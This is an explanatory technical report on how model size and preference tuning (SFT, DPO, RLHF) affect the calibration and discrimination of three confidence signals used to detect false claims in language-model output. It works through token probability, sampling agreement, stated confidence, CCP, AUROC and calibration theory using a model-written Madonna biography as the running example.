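# How model size and preference tuning change which confidence signals detect false claims

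## The three confidence signals, the training stages and the two ways of scoring a signal

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token and then picks one. It produces true and invented sentences by the same procedure, and both read equally well. A long answer therefore often contains some of each, and a reader can't easily tell which is which without a reference work.

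A confidence signal is a number computed from a model's behaviour to estimate whether a statement in its answer is true. Three are widely used: the probabilities of the tokens, the agreement between repeated answers to the same prompt, and the confidence the model states when asked. Developers usually train a model further before release so that it follows instructions and gives answers people like. This tuning changes the signals, and so does the size of the model. These changes can damage a signal in two ways. Its values may become too high while true statements still score above false ones, or true statements may no longer score above false ones.

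### Splitting an answer into claims

A whole answer, or even a sentence, is too large a unit for a true-or-false label because it can contain both true and false information. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. ChatGPT's sentences held an average of 4.4 pieces of information, and about 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported information. *FActScore* therefore splits each biography into short statements with one piece of information each, called atomic facts in the paper and claims in this report.

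InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, split the text into claims, and human annotators corrected the splits. Other annotators then checked each claim against the English Wikipedia and marked it supported, not supported or irrelevant. A tenth of the data was labelled by two people, who agreed in 88% to 96% of cases, depending on the system. In this literature, "false" therefore usually means "not supported by Wikipedia", although an unsupported claim can still be true. When Min and colleagues rechecked 30 unsupported claims from one system, they attributed three to annotation error, typically because the person's Wikipedia page left out a minor detail.

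Hand labelling cost about $4 per biography, so later experiments mostly use a model instead. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to split the text into claims and check them. The researchers reviewed 30 samples themselves and found an error rate of 6.4%. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for both steps and dropped subjective claims, which can't be verified. If a few percent of the labels are wrong, even a perfect signal will appear to make mistakes.

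### One false claim under three signals

*Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) includes a short model-written biography of Madonna. Its claims include a birth date of August 16, 1958, a birthplace of Bay City, Michigan, record sales of more than 300 million, and 20 Grammy Awards. The number of Grammys is wrong. The scores below are illustrative, but the methods for calculating them are the ones researchers use.

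Token probability needs nothing beyond the original answer. One finds the words that express the claim, looks up the probability the model gave to each of them given all the text before it, and multiplies:

confidence = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose "won" had probability 0.9, "20" had 0.25 and "Grammy" had 0.95. The product is 0.21, which is low, as it should be. But a product shrinks with every extra word, so long claims look doubtful just because they are long. The geometric mean removes this effect and is 0.60 here (its inverse is the perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicted a text). Another option is to use the most uncertain position in the claim, which Fadeeva and colleagues found slightly better than perplexity in most cases.

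Token probability is a noisy signal because it drops for reasons unrelated to facts. In *Kernel Token Contradiction*, Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2026) give the example of an answer that quotes a wrong price of $1,699. If the model splits its probability between "699" and "499" after "$1,", the two continuations contradict each other and the price is in doubt. A split between "an" and "the" a few words later affects only the wording. Fadeeva and colleagues identify another source of noise, which is uncertainty about which claim to make next. A biography may turn to a person's field of study or year of graduation, and both claims can be true. Multiplying the raw token probabilities combines all these kinds of uncertainty into one score.

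Sampling agreement uses only the model's text. The model answers the same prompt again, say ten times, and a second model judges whether each new answer supports the claim. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) is an early method of this kind. If three of ten new biographies mention 20 Grammys, five give another number and two don't mention Grammys, the agreement is 3/10, or 0.3. *Atomic Calibration* also tries a variant that leaves out answers like the last two, which would give 3/8, or about 0.38. Bouchard and colleagues replace the yes-or-no judgement with a probability that the new answer implies the claim, and average it over ten samples.

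All these versions are based on the idea that a fact the model has learned well will recur across samples, while a guess will vary. That holds only if the samples can differ. A model that writes nearly the same biography ten times will score its wrong Grammy count at ten out of ten. The same happens with an error the model learned well from its training text.

Stated confidence, usually called "verbalized confidence" in the literature, is obtained by asking the model. The prompt in *Atomic Calibration* asks the model to rate from 0 to 10 how confident it is that the statement is true; an answer of 9 for the Grammys would count as 0.9. A related signal, P(True), comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022). The prompt asks whether the claim is true or false, and the signal is the probability the model gives the token "True" rather than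 the word it writes. This matters because a model may write "True" for both the birthplace and the Grammys while giving that token a probability of 0.98 in one case and 0.70 in the other.

The signals also differ in what they require. Token probabilities need no extra queries, but they are available only where the provider reveals them. Bouchard and colleagues had to leave out one probability-based score for Meta's Llama 4 because the interface they used did not return probabilities. Measuring agreement over ten samples requires ten more answers, plus about 250 comparisons for a typical answer of 25 claims. Stated confidence takes a short extra query per claim and works with any chat service. P(True) needs both the extra query and token probabilities.

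### What each stage of training optimizes

Pretraining produces a base model by adjusting the model to give the highest possible probability to each next token in a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same objective to example instructions and answers, so the model learns to imitate them. Preference tuning then shifts the model towards answers that people, or an automated judge, prefer to the alternatives. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this by sampling answers and rewarding those that score well with a reward model, a second network that predicts human preferences. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the stage most associated with reasoning models, rewards the model when a program confirms that its answer is correct,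 as in mathematics or coding.

Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is an example of how the stages fit together. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by 100 billion tokens of more selective text and another 50 or 100 billion for handling long documents. From the same base they built a Think model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and an Instruct model, which answers directly. Both models, not just the reasoning one, went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable answers, in that order. A side branch, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

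The release includes the model after each stage. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, used such checkpoints in two model families to trace a change in the models' judgements to SFT. Most comparisons have only a base model and a finished chat model, so they cannot show which stage caused a change. For some models even the base is unavailable, as Ettinger and colleagues note of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3. The word "base" is also used less strictly now. Olmo 3's pre-tuning data deliberately include some instructions and reasoning traces, so its base model has already been trained on the kind of text that SFT supplies.

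### What counts as a larger model

Scale means the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Kadavath and colleagues studied models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters. All four share the same architecture and training set-up, so the comparison isolates the effect of size about as well as such a comparison can. *Atomic Calibration* covers models with 7 to 72 billion parameters from three families. Some are "mixture" models, which use only part of their parameters for each token, so a single parameter count is somewhat misleading for them.

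Many commercial developers keep their models' parameter counts secret, so accuracy, the share of a model's claims that are true, usually stands in for size. On biographies, Bouchard and colleagues measured 79% for GPT-4o and 65% for GPT-4o mini, which is consistent with mini being the smaller model. But accuracy is only a rough guide to size. Gemini 2.5 Pro led Gemini 2.5 Flash by one point on biographies and trailed it by two on science and geography. Accuracy also depends on the subject and on how much a model says. Each model is also tested on its own claims, so a stronger model is tested on a different set of errors, which may quite possibly be harder to detect.

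### Ranking and calibration

A signal can be good in two separate ways. It discriminates if true claims tend to get higher scores than false ones. It is calibrated if its scores can be read as probabilities, so that 70% of claims scored 0.7 are true.

The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Its meaning is simpler than its name. Draw one true claim and one false claim at random; AUROC is the probability that the true one has the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

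AUROC = P(s_true > s_false) + ½ P(s_true = s_false)

A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance. The measure depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not show whether they are too high.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how closely confidence matches accuracy. To compute it, one sorts the claims into bins by confidence, takes the absolute difference between mean confidence and the share of true claims in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its number of claims. A low ECE doesn't show that a signal can separate true claims from false ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, point out that giving every claim a confidence equal to overall accuracy yields an ECE of zero. The Brier score, the mean squared difference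 between confidence and outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), reflects both calibration and the ability to separate true claims from false ones. Lower is better, and a constant confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25.

Four claims are enough to see the measures come apart. Two are true and two are false, so accuracy is 0.5.

| Case | Confidences (true, true, false, false) | AUROC | Mean confidence minus accuracy | Brier score |
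|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| After tuning | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| After tuning, all tied | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Tied, then recalibrated | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

There are four ways to pair a true claim with a false one. Before tuning the true claim wins every time, and after tuning it still does, although mean confidence has risen from 0.65 to 0.95. (The column of differences equals the ECE if all four claims share one bin. With ten bins of equal width the first row would have an ECE of 0.35 instead of 0.15, which is a reason to be wary of ECE on small samples and of comparisons between papers that bin differently.)

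Because of the overconfidence in the second row, a rule that flags every claim below 0.65 catches both false claims before tuning but neither afterwards. This is easy to fix by raising the threshold to 0.96 or fitting a curve that maps 0.99 back to 0.9, 0.97 to 0.7 and so on. Finding the right curve requires some labelled claims, but the signal still ranks the claims in the same order. *proxymate* (2026) gives a short proof that a strictly increasing function leaves AUROC unchanged, because it preserves every pairwise comparison and AUROC depends only on those comparisons.

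The same proof shows that recalibration cannot improve a poor ranking. Because the four scores are all 1.0, any function must map them to the same value. The best value is 0.5, which is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding the false claims. Recalibration can correct overconfidence, but separating tied claims requires going back to the model and measuring something else.

Platt scaling passes the score through a fitted S-shaped curve, and temperature scaling stretches or compresses it by a single factor. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) notes that neither method changes AUROC when applied to the final score. Histogram binning can change AUROC because it replaces each score with the observed accuracy of its bin, which creates ties and can reorder claims.

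Real signals seldom give every claim the same score. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), 87% to 97% of the stated confidences were at the ceiling, so most claims were tied. If half of 100 claims are false and 90 of the 100 are at the ceiling, AUROC reaches only 0.6 even when all ten exceptions are false claims.

High scores become tied sooner when a signal has coarser resolution. Token probabilities have many decimals, so 0.97 and 0.95 remain distinct. On a 0-to-10 scale, the second row of the table becomes 10, 10, 10 and 9, and AUROC falls from 1.0 to 0.75. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that agreement between samples is also coarse, since ten samples allow only eleven different values. If a false claim has a 95% chance of appearing in each sample, and the samples are independent, it will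 get the maximum score about 60% of the time.

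## Why pretraining calibrates a model's answers and preference tuning can undo it

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple, 2025) found that in base models, the share of samples that agree on an answer usually matches the chance that the answer is right. There is no obvious reason for this match, because pretraining rewards a model only for predicting the next token and does not score whole answers. The paper proposes an explanation for calibration, though not for discrimination, and it suggests why preference tuning can break the match.

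### From repeated answers to a confidence

Asked for the capital of France, a model may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. These strings have different token probabilities but mean the same thing. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore sort the possible answers into semantic clusters, groups of answers with the same meaning. If p(z | x) is the probability that the model writes answer z to question x, the share of cluster k is

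share(k) = sum of p(z | x) over all answers z in cluster k

The model's confidence c is the share of its largest cluster, and the model counts as right if that cluster contains the true answer. It is calibrated if it is right on 70% of the questions where c is 0.7, and so on for every other value. We can't add up the probabilities of all possible answers, so we estimate c by sampling. If 35 of 50 samples mean "Paris", c is about 0.7. This is sampling agreement applied to a whole short answer instead of a claim from a longer one.

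### Why miscalibration leaves an easy gain

Suppose a model has 70% confidence on a set of questions but gets only 60% of them right. Making every answer in the largest cluster a little less likely on those questions, and every other answer a little more likely, would lower the model's training loss. This correction doesn't require knowing which answers are wrong.

The gain is easy to compute. Pretraining minimizes cross-entropy, the average of −log p(y | x), where y is the text that actually follows. To bring the largest cluster from 0.7 down to 0.6, one multiplies the probability of each answer in it by 0.6/0.7, or 0.86, and the probability of each other answer by 0.4/0.3, or 1.33. The true answer is in the largest cluster 60% of the time, so the loss changes by

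−0.6 × log(0.86) − 0.4 × log(1.33) ≈ −0.023

per question, using natural logarithms. The same correction would raise the loss of a model that really was right 70% of the time.

Theorem 7 of the paper turns this example into an equivalence. Take any function τ that assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each level of confidence, and use it to adjust the model:

p′(z | x) ∝ p(z | x) × exp(τ(c)) if z is in the largest cluster

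p′(z | x) ∝ p(z | x) otherwise

(The sign ∝ means "proportional to": one rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In the example, τ(0.7) is about −0.44.) The theorem states that two conditions are equivalent for any model, any way of clustering answers and any set of questions:

P(true answer is in the largest cluster | c) = c, for every value of c

average of −log p(y | x) ≤ average of −log p′(y | x), for every τ

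In words, a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment that depends only on its confidence would lower its loss.

The proof is short. If one applies the adjustment with a small strength ε, the loss changes at the rate

average of τ(c) × (c − correct)

where "correct" is 1 if the true answer is in the largest cluster and 0 if not. In a calibrated model, c − correct averages to zero at every level of confidence, so the rate is zero whatever τ is. The loss is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of ε, so a point where it is flat is a minimum. If the average is not zero at some level of confidence, a τ with the right sign at that level lowers the loss.

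Nakkiran and colleagues also prove that a model is close to calibrated if and only if it is close to this kind of optimum. This approximate result matters because the reduction in loss from correcting a calibration error shrinks with roughly the square of the error. A model with 62% confidence and 60% accuracy could reduce its loss by less than 0.001 per question by closing that gap, so pretraining does little to correct errors this small and should leave the model well calibrated but not perfectly so.

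### Which steps are proved

Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture that pretraining finds every improvement that is easy for the model to learn. They need this assumption because Theorem 7 does not show that any real model meets its conditions. The conjecture is fairly modest, since it doesn't require the model to be the best possible. In earlier work that supports it, Błasiok and colleagues proved the weaker statement that if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, then minimizing the loss over somewhat larger networks leaves nothing to gain from those adjustments.

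It remains to show that the adjustment is easy to learn. A model writes one token at a time, so it can't lower the probability of all Paris-type answers at once. It has to start with the first token, before the answer exists. Theorem 10 gives the rule:

new probability of a token ∝ old probability × [1 + (exp(τ) − 1) × g]

Here g is the chance that the answer will end up in the largest cluster if the model writes that token next. In the example, exp(τ) is about 0.64. "Paris" has a g near 1, so the rule multiplies its probability by about 0.64. "Rome" has a g near 0 and keeps its weight. "The" could begin either answer, and with a g of 0.7 its factor is about 0.75. By the theorem, a very small circuit can make this correction if it has the values of g. The theorem doesn't show that training would produce the circuit, so this step too is partly conjecture.

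A base model should therefore be calibrated on questions where it can predict, before writing anything, how its own answers will be distributed over the clusters, even if it can't predict which cluster is true. Nakkiran and colleagues draw three predictions from this condition. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. Preference tuning and other reinforcement learning can break calibration because they don't minimize cross-entropy. Chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before the answer, can break calibration even in a base model, because the model often can't predict the result of a calculation it hasn't done yet.

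The theory covers only the largest cluster of answers, so it may not apply to a claim taken from one sample, which could belong to a smaller cluster. It also requires the questions to resemble the training text, and the model is then calibrated to what that text contains. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect calibration to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions.

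Calibration is also harder to interpret for long answers. The theorem allows any clustering, so one could sort sampled biographies of Madonna by whether they mention 20 Grammys, another number or no Grammys at all. If the model is calibrated, the share of samples in each group would match the share of real biographies in that group, which depends on what biographers choose to include as well as on what is true.

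### Tests on base and tuned models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, including Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models. The questions came from two mathematics datasets, GSM8K (grade-school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level), and two factual datasets, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. The researchers used up to 10,000 questions per dataset, put five worked examples in each prompt and drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The prompts asked for a word or phrase, a full sentence or, for mathematics only, a chain of thought. When matching the final answers as text was not enough, another model extracted and clustered them.

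Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and they were about as well calibrated in full sentences as in single words. This fits the theory, which requires the model to predict the meaning of its answer but not the wording.

Size made no significant difference to the base models' calibration. Even those with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated, and calibration error did not correlate with accuracy across models. Kadavath and colleagues, among others, had found that larger base models are better calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but they measured the probability of a single answer token. Both findings can be right. A small model may know less and spread its samples more widely, in which case its lower confidence is justified.

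The tuned models were often miscalibrated, typically with too much confidence. In one model family, Nakkiran and colleagues separated the stages of tuning by comparing the base model Mistral-7B-v0.1 with two Zephyr models built from it, one after SFT alone and one after SFT and DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT models were better calibrated. This is consistent with the theory, because SFT minimizes cross-entropy, as pretraining does, and DPO does not.

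Another possible explanation for tuned models' miscalibration is the chat format. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier work tested tuned models only in that format, and asks whether they are miscalibrated in general or just when they follow it. Nakkiran and colleagues' comparison of base and tuned models has this weakness, since they tested each tuned model using its chat template. But they used a template for both Zephyr models, so the format alone can't explain why the DPO model was worse calibrated than the SFT model.

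SFT is not harmless in every case, however. The theoretical reason for trusting it is that cross-entropy pulls the model towards the distribution of its training examples. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, prove a bound of this kind for the probability that two samples coincide:

|P_model(two samples coincide) − P_data(two samples coincide)| ≤ √KL(data ‖ model)

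The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. Here it is the part of the cross-entropy that better training could still remove. As it approaches zero, the model's samples must become as varied as the data. With limited data, the samples can be too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the dataset. The guarantee also depends on the examples, because a model that learns from one confident answer per question learns to match confident answers. Skobelev and colleagues cite work in which some model families lost most of their variety during SFT and others during DPO, so the Zephyr result may not apply to every family.

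As predicted, chain-of-thought broke calibration on mathematics, and it made base models underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common final answer was almost always right, but often only a small plurality of chains reached it because many chains contained errors. If 20 of 50 chains reach the right number and the others scatter over different wrong ones, confidence is 0.4 on a question the model gets right. Tuned models using chain-of-thought were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2. The same base models were calibrated on these problems when they had to answer immediately, so the miscalibration comes from the reasoning, not from mathematics as a subject.

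Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed cause directly. They added a small set of trainable weights (a LoRA adapter) to Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and trained it to produce each model's final GSM8K answers straight from the question. The models were well calibrated when the adapter closely matched their own distribution of answers, and poorly calibrated when it did not. The poor cases were mainly those using chain-of-thought, and the only other was the smallest model answering in full sentences. The experiment covers only 15 combinations of model and answer style, all on one dataset, but the adapter's match is measured without using the correct answers, which makes its agreement with calibration more impressive.

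### What preference tuning optimizes

Preference tuning replaces the next-token loss with a reward r(y), a score for the whole answer. To keep the model from drifting too far, RLHF subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model p_ref, usually the model after SFT. For a given prompt, training looks for the distribution p that maximizes

average of r(y) under p − β × KL(p ‖ p_ref)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best p has a simple formula. KL(p ‖ p_ref) is the average of log(p(y) / p_ref(y)) under p, so one can move the reward inside the logarithm and rewrite the whole objective as

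−β × average of log[ p(y) / (p_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)) ]

Let Z be the sum of p_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, and let p\* be those same terms divided by Z. The objective then equals β log Z − β KL(p ‖ p\*). The first term doesn't depend on p, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The maximum is therefore at p = p\*, or

p\*(y) ∝ p_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

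DPO aims at the same optimum.

A small β makes the tuned model's probabilities very sensitive to differences in reward. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. In its example, 80% of raters prefer one answer and 20% prefer another, which the standard reward model turns into a reward difference of log(80/20). If β is 0.1 and the reference model gives both answers equal probability, the odds become 4 to the power of 10, about a million to one, and the tuned model gives the majority answer 99.9999% of the time. If majorities of that size are right about 80% of the time on factual questions, the model's confidence is about 20 percentage points too high.

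Slocum and colleagues trace this to the KL penalty, which has two effects controlled by a single weight, β. It favours answers to which the reference model gives high probability, and it keeps the distribution spread out. Lowering β to give the reward more influence weakens both.

The formula describes the end point of ideal training. Real runs usually stop earlier, but they can be expected to sharpen the model's distribution along the way too. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, studied how rewarding one sample changes a model's other outputs. Internal representations of different texts tend to point in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. Because of this similarity, part of the update from a positively rewarded sample also makes the sampled token more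 likely in other contexts. The model draws the samples itself, so its most likely tokens come up most often and positive rewards make them more likely still. This is only a tendency, because the argument doesn't cover samples without a positive reward or the other of the update's two components.

### What happens if raters like typical text

A reward can sharpen a model's answers even if it contains no information about which answer is true. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this happens when people prefer typical text, meaning text that a base model finds likely. They write the reward as

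r(y) = r_true(y) + α × log p_ref(y)

where r_true is the real usefulness of the answer and α is the strength of the liking for typical text. Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives

p\*(y) ∝ p_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

If raters consider several answers equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels out, leaving the reference distribution raised to a power greater than 1.

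If the reference model gives three different answers to a question, with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and α/β is 2, then the exponent is 3. Cubing the shares gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing each by their sum, 0.16, gives new shares of about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The leading answer's share rises from half to more than three quarters, though the model has learned nothing about which answer is true.

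This example assumes that each answer has one wording. The power applies to whole strings, so the number of wordings can change which answer leads. Suppose the leading answer's 0.5 is split evenly over five phrasings, while each of the others has one. The five cubes of 0.1 add up to only 0.005, and the shares become 0.125, 0.675 and 0.2. The second answer now leads only because its probability was not split among several phrasings.

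Sharpening can also change how questions rank by confidence when there are more than two possible answers. With only two, the ranking stays the same because a larger share always remains larger. For example, one question might have answer shares of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, while another has a leading answer with 0.45 and eleven others with 0.05 each. The first question has the higher confidence before sharpening, but an exponent of 3 changes its confidence to about 0.52 and that of the second to about 0.99. Whether AUROC rises or falls then depends on which question the model gets right. Sharpening also creates ties, because ten samples can no longer distinguish many of the high confidence values.

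There is fairly good evidence that raters prefer typical text. Zhang and colleagues studied 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, with the responses in each pair matched on rated correctness. The response to which a base model assigned the higher per-token likelihood got the higher helpfulness rating more often than chance, with an estimated α of 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 using GLM 4.5. Moving from one standard deviation below average typicality to one above raised a response's chance of getting the higher rating by 17 to 19 percentage points. In four other preference datasets, five base models gave the preferred response the higher likelihood in 52% to 62% of pairs.

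Those four datasets are weaker evidence because Zhang and colleagues couldn't match their pairs on correctness, so part of the effect may be that better answers are also more typical. The ratings in one of them, UltraFeedback, also come from GPT-4 rather than people. Even in HelpSteer, raters may prefer typical text because it is clearer, which does make it more helpful. But the reason for the preference doesn't matter for calibration. If raters reward any trait that correlates with high likelihood but not with truth, tuning raises the model's confidence without raising its accuracy.

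The estimated α can't go directly into the formula either, because Zhang and colleagues measured likelihood per token and the formula uses the likelihood of the whole answer. For a 20-token answer, an α of 0.57 per token corresponds to about 0.03 for the whole answer. α/β is then roughly 0.3 when β is 0.1 and 3 when β is 0.01. The example's value of 2 is therefore possible but towards the high end, and the effect would be smaller for longer answers.

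Replacing human raters with a model doesn't obviously remove the bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier work in which model judges that seemed to favour their own writing were favouring any text they found easy to predict. The paper itself finds that further training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes which text the model prefers as a judge. This is some evidence against a feedback loop in which each tuned judge prefers typical text more strongly than the last. The paper also cites earlier evidence that the quality of generated text falls at both ends of the likelihood range, so a reward that rises steadily with likelihood can only approximate quality.

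### When sharper answers are justified

Sharpening can be appropriate, because a reward that tracked the truth would also concentrate the samples. For example, a calibrated model might give three answers to each of many questions, with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and these answers would be right 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. We can compare the optimum for this model under different rewards. The rewards for truth give 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one, with β set to 0.5.

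| Reward | Average share of the leading answer | How often the leading answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| None (before tuning) | 0.50 | 50% |
| Typical text, α/β = 2 | 0.78 | 50% |
| Truth, and the model can learn which answer is true | 0.80 | 100% |
| Truth, but the model can't tell which answer is true | 0.62 | 50% |

The second and third rows have almost the same confidence, but the reward for typical text leaves the model badly overconfident, while the reward for truth leaves it underconfident. A rise in agreement between samples therefore doesn't prove that tuning has damaged calibration, and one has to compare it with the change in accuracy.

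The last row shows that even a reward that tracks truth perfectly can cause overconfidence. If the model can't work out which answer is true, each answer's average reward is its chance of being right, so the policy that maximizes reward favours the likeliest one. With β = 0.1, the leading answer's share reaches 0.91 while accuracy stays at 50%. Cross-entropy avoids this because its minimum is at the true probabilities. The problem applies to obscure facts that a model can't deduce from other things it has learned, such as the year a minor figure graduated.

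Whether a tuned model ends up overconfident thus depends on its reward, its β, how long training runs and what the model can learn. Nakkiran and colleagues say only that their theory gives no reason to expect calibration after preference tuning but doesn't rule it out.

Some tuned models do seem to stay calibrated. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) tested instruction-tuned and reasoning models on seven sets of science and mathematics questions. They sampled ten responses to each prompt and found that agreement on the final answer was well calibrated, even though the models reasoned before answering and their responses ran to hundreds or thousands of tokens. This conflicts with the general impression from Nakkiran and colleagues' results, but not with the theory.

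Differences in set-up may explain part of the conflict. On the multiple-choice sets, Müller and colleagues had the models judge each option separately as correct or incorrect, so there were only two clusters, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues allowed any answer. Müller and colleagues also examined calibration plots, but their main summary measure is the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which can be perfect even if every confidence is ten points too high. They left base models out of this test because those models did not understand the task well enough, so the results do not show whether tuning made calibration better or worse.

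## Token probabilities before and after tuning

Tuning tends to push token probabilities towards 1, which makes them unreliable estimates of how likely an answer is to be right. It is less clear whether tuning also changes which claims score higher than others. Experiments that compare models before and after tuning mostly use questions with one-letter or short answers, while the main experiments on claims in long text use tuned models without their base versions.

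### From words to a claim score

Suppose a model writes "Madonna was born in 1958" and gives "born" a probability of 0.90, "in" 0.70 and "1958" 0.36. We can ignore the first two words, which are nearly certain after a request for her biography. The product of the three probabilities is 0.23, and their geometric mean is 0.61. The mean log-probability is the logarithm of the geometric mean, about −0.49, so it ranks claims in the same order. The minimum probability is 0.36, for "1958".

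Entropy also takes into account the words the model could have written instead. At each position it is

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

where the sum runs over the alternatives. It is zero if one word has all the probability and highest if all the alternatives are equally likely. A claim's score is usually the highest entropy among its words. Entropy is a fine-grained measure, so it can differ between two questions even if ten samples would all agree on both.

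Multiplying the scores of individual words seems to be the best way to combine them. Dentan and colleagues compared the product with the mean, the maximum and the geometric mean on 16 models, and the product gave the best results for every type of word score they tried. This is a little surprising, because a product penalizes long claims. The penalty may be informative, though, since a claim with more content can be wrong in more ways.

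All these scores are limited because they don't account for what the alternatives mean. The 0.36 for "1958" could reflect doubt about the year or the possibility that the model would have named her birthplace first.

### Claim-conditioned probability, worked on a date

Fadeeva and colleagues designed claim-conditioned probability (CCP) to separate these two cases. It counts only the alternatives that would keep the claim's meaning or contradict it:

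CCP(word) = P(same meaning) / [P(same meaning) + P(contradiction)]

CCP sorts the alternatives by swapping each into the claim and passing the result to a natural language inference (NLI) model, a small classifier that judges whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. CCP leaves out any alternative that does neither, because it belongs to a different kind of claim.

The table shows made-up probabilities for the five most likely words after "was born in", for Madonna and for a little-known painter. In both cases the model writes "1958".

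| Probability | Madonna was born in … | The painter was born in … |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 1958 (same meaning) | 1958 (same meaning) |
| 0.30 | Bay City (neither) | 1957 (contradiction) |
| 0.14 | Michigan (neither) | 1959 (contradiction) |
| 0.08 | August (neither) | 1960 (contradiction) |
| 0.04 | 1959 (contradiction) | Ohio (neither) |

The two columns have the same probabilities, so the product, the mean log-probability, the minimum and the entropy are the same for both. But CCP is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.04) = 0.90 for Madonna and 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.30 + 0.14 + 0.08) = 0.41 for the painter. The model is fairly sure of Madonna's birth year and is undecided only about whether to give the year or the place, while its answer for the painter is close to a guess.

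The CCP of a whole claim is the product of the CCPs of its words. Function words such as "in" count as 1, which raised AUROC by 0.03 in Fadeeva and colleagues' tests. They used the ten most likely alternatives at each position, and using only five lowered AUROC by 0.02. AUROC fell further, by more than 0.07, when they gave the NLI model everything earlier in the sentence instead of just the claim.

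CCP can't detect a false claim to which the model assigns a high probability. If the model had learned a wrong year for Madonna and gave it a probability of 0.95, CCP would be high too.

### How well the scores rank claims in long text

LM-Polygraph, a software library and benchmark for confidence signals, includes a test on claims. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2025), Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues had instruction-tuned models write biographies of 100 famous people. GPT-4 split the biographies into claims, matched each claim to its tokens and judged whether it was true. Its judgements matched human annotators' on 98% of sampled claims in English and 89% in Arabic, Russian and Chinese. The table gives the AUROC of four token-based scores.

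| Model and language | Product | Perplexity | Highest entropy | CCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, English | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Jais 13B, English | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Jais 13B, Arabic | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Vikhr 7B, Russian | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Yi 6B, Chinese | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.61 |

CCP is the best token-based score in every row, by between 0.03 and 0.11. This suggests that a good part of the noise in raw token probabilities comes from wording and from the choice of what to mention next. But even at 0.74, a false claim outscores a true one in about a quarter of pairs. In Chinese, the three simpler scores are barely better than chance.

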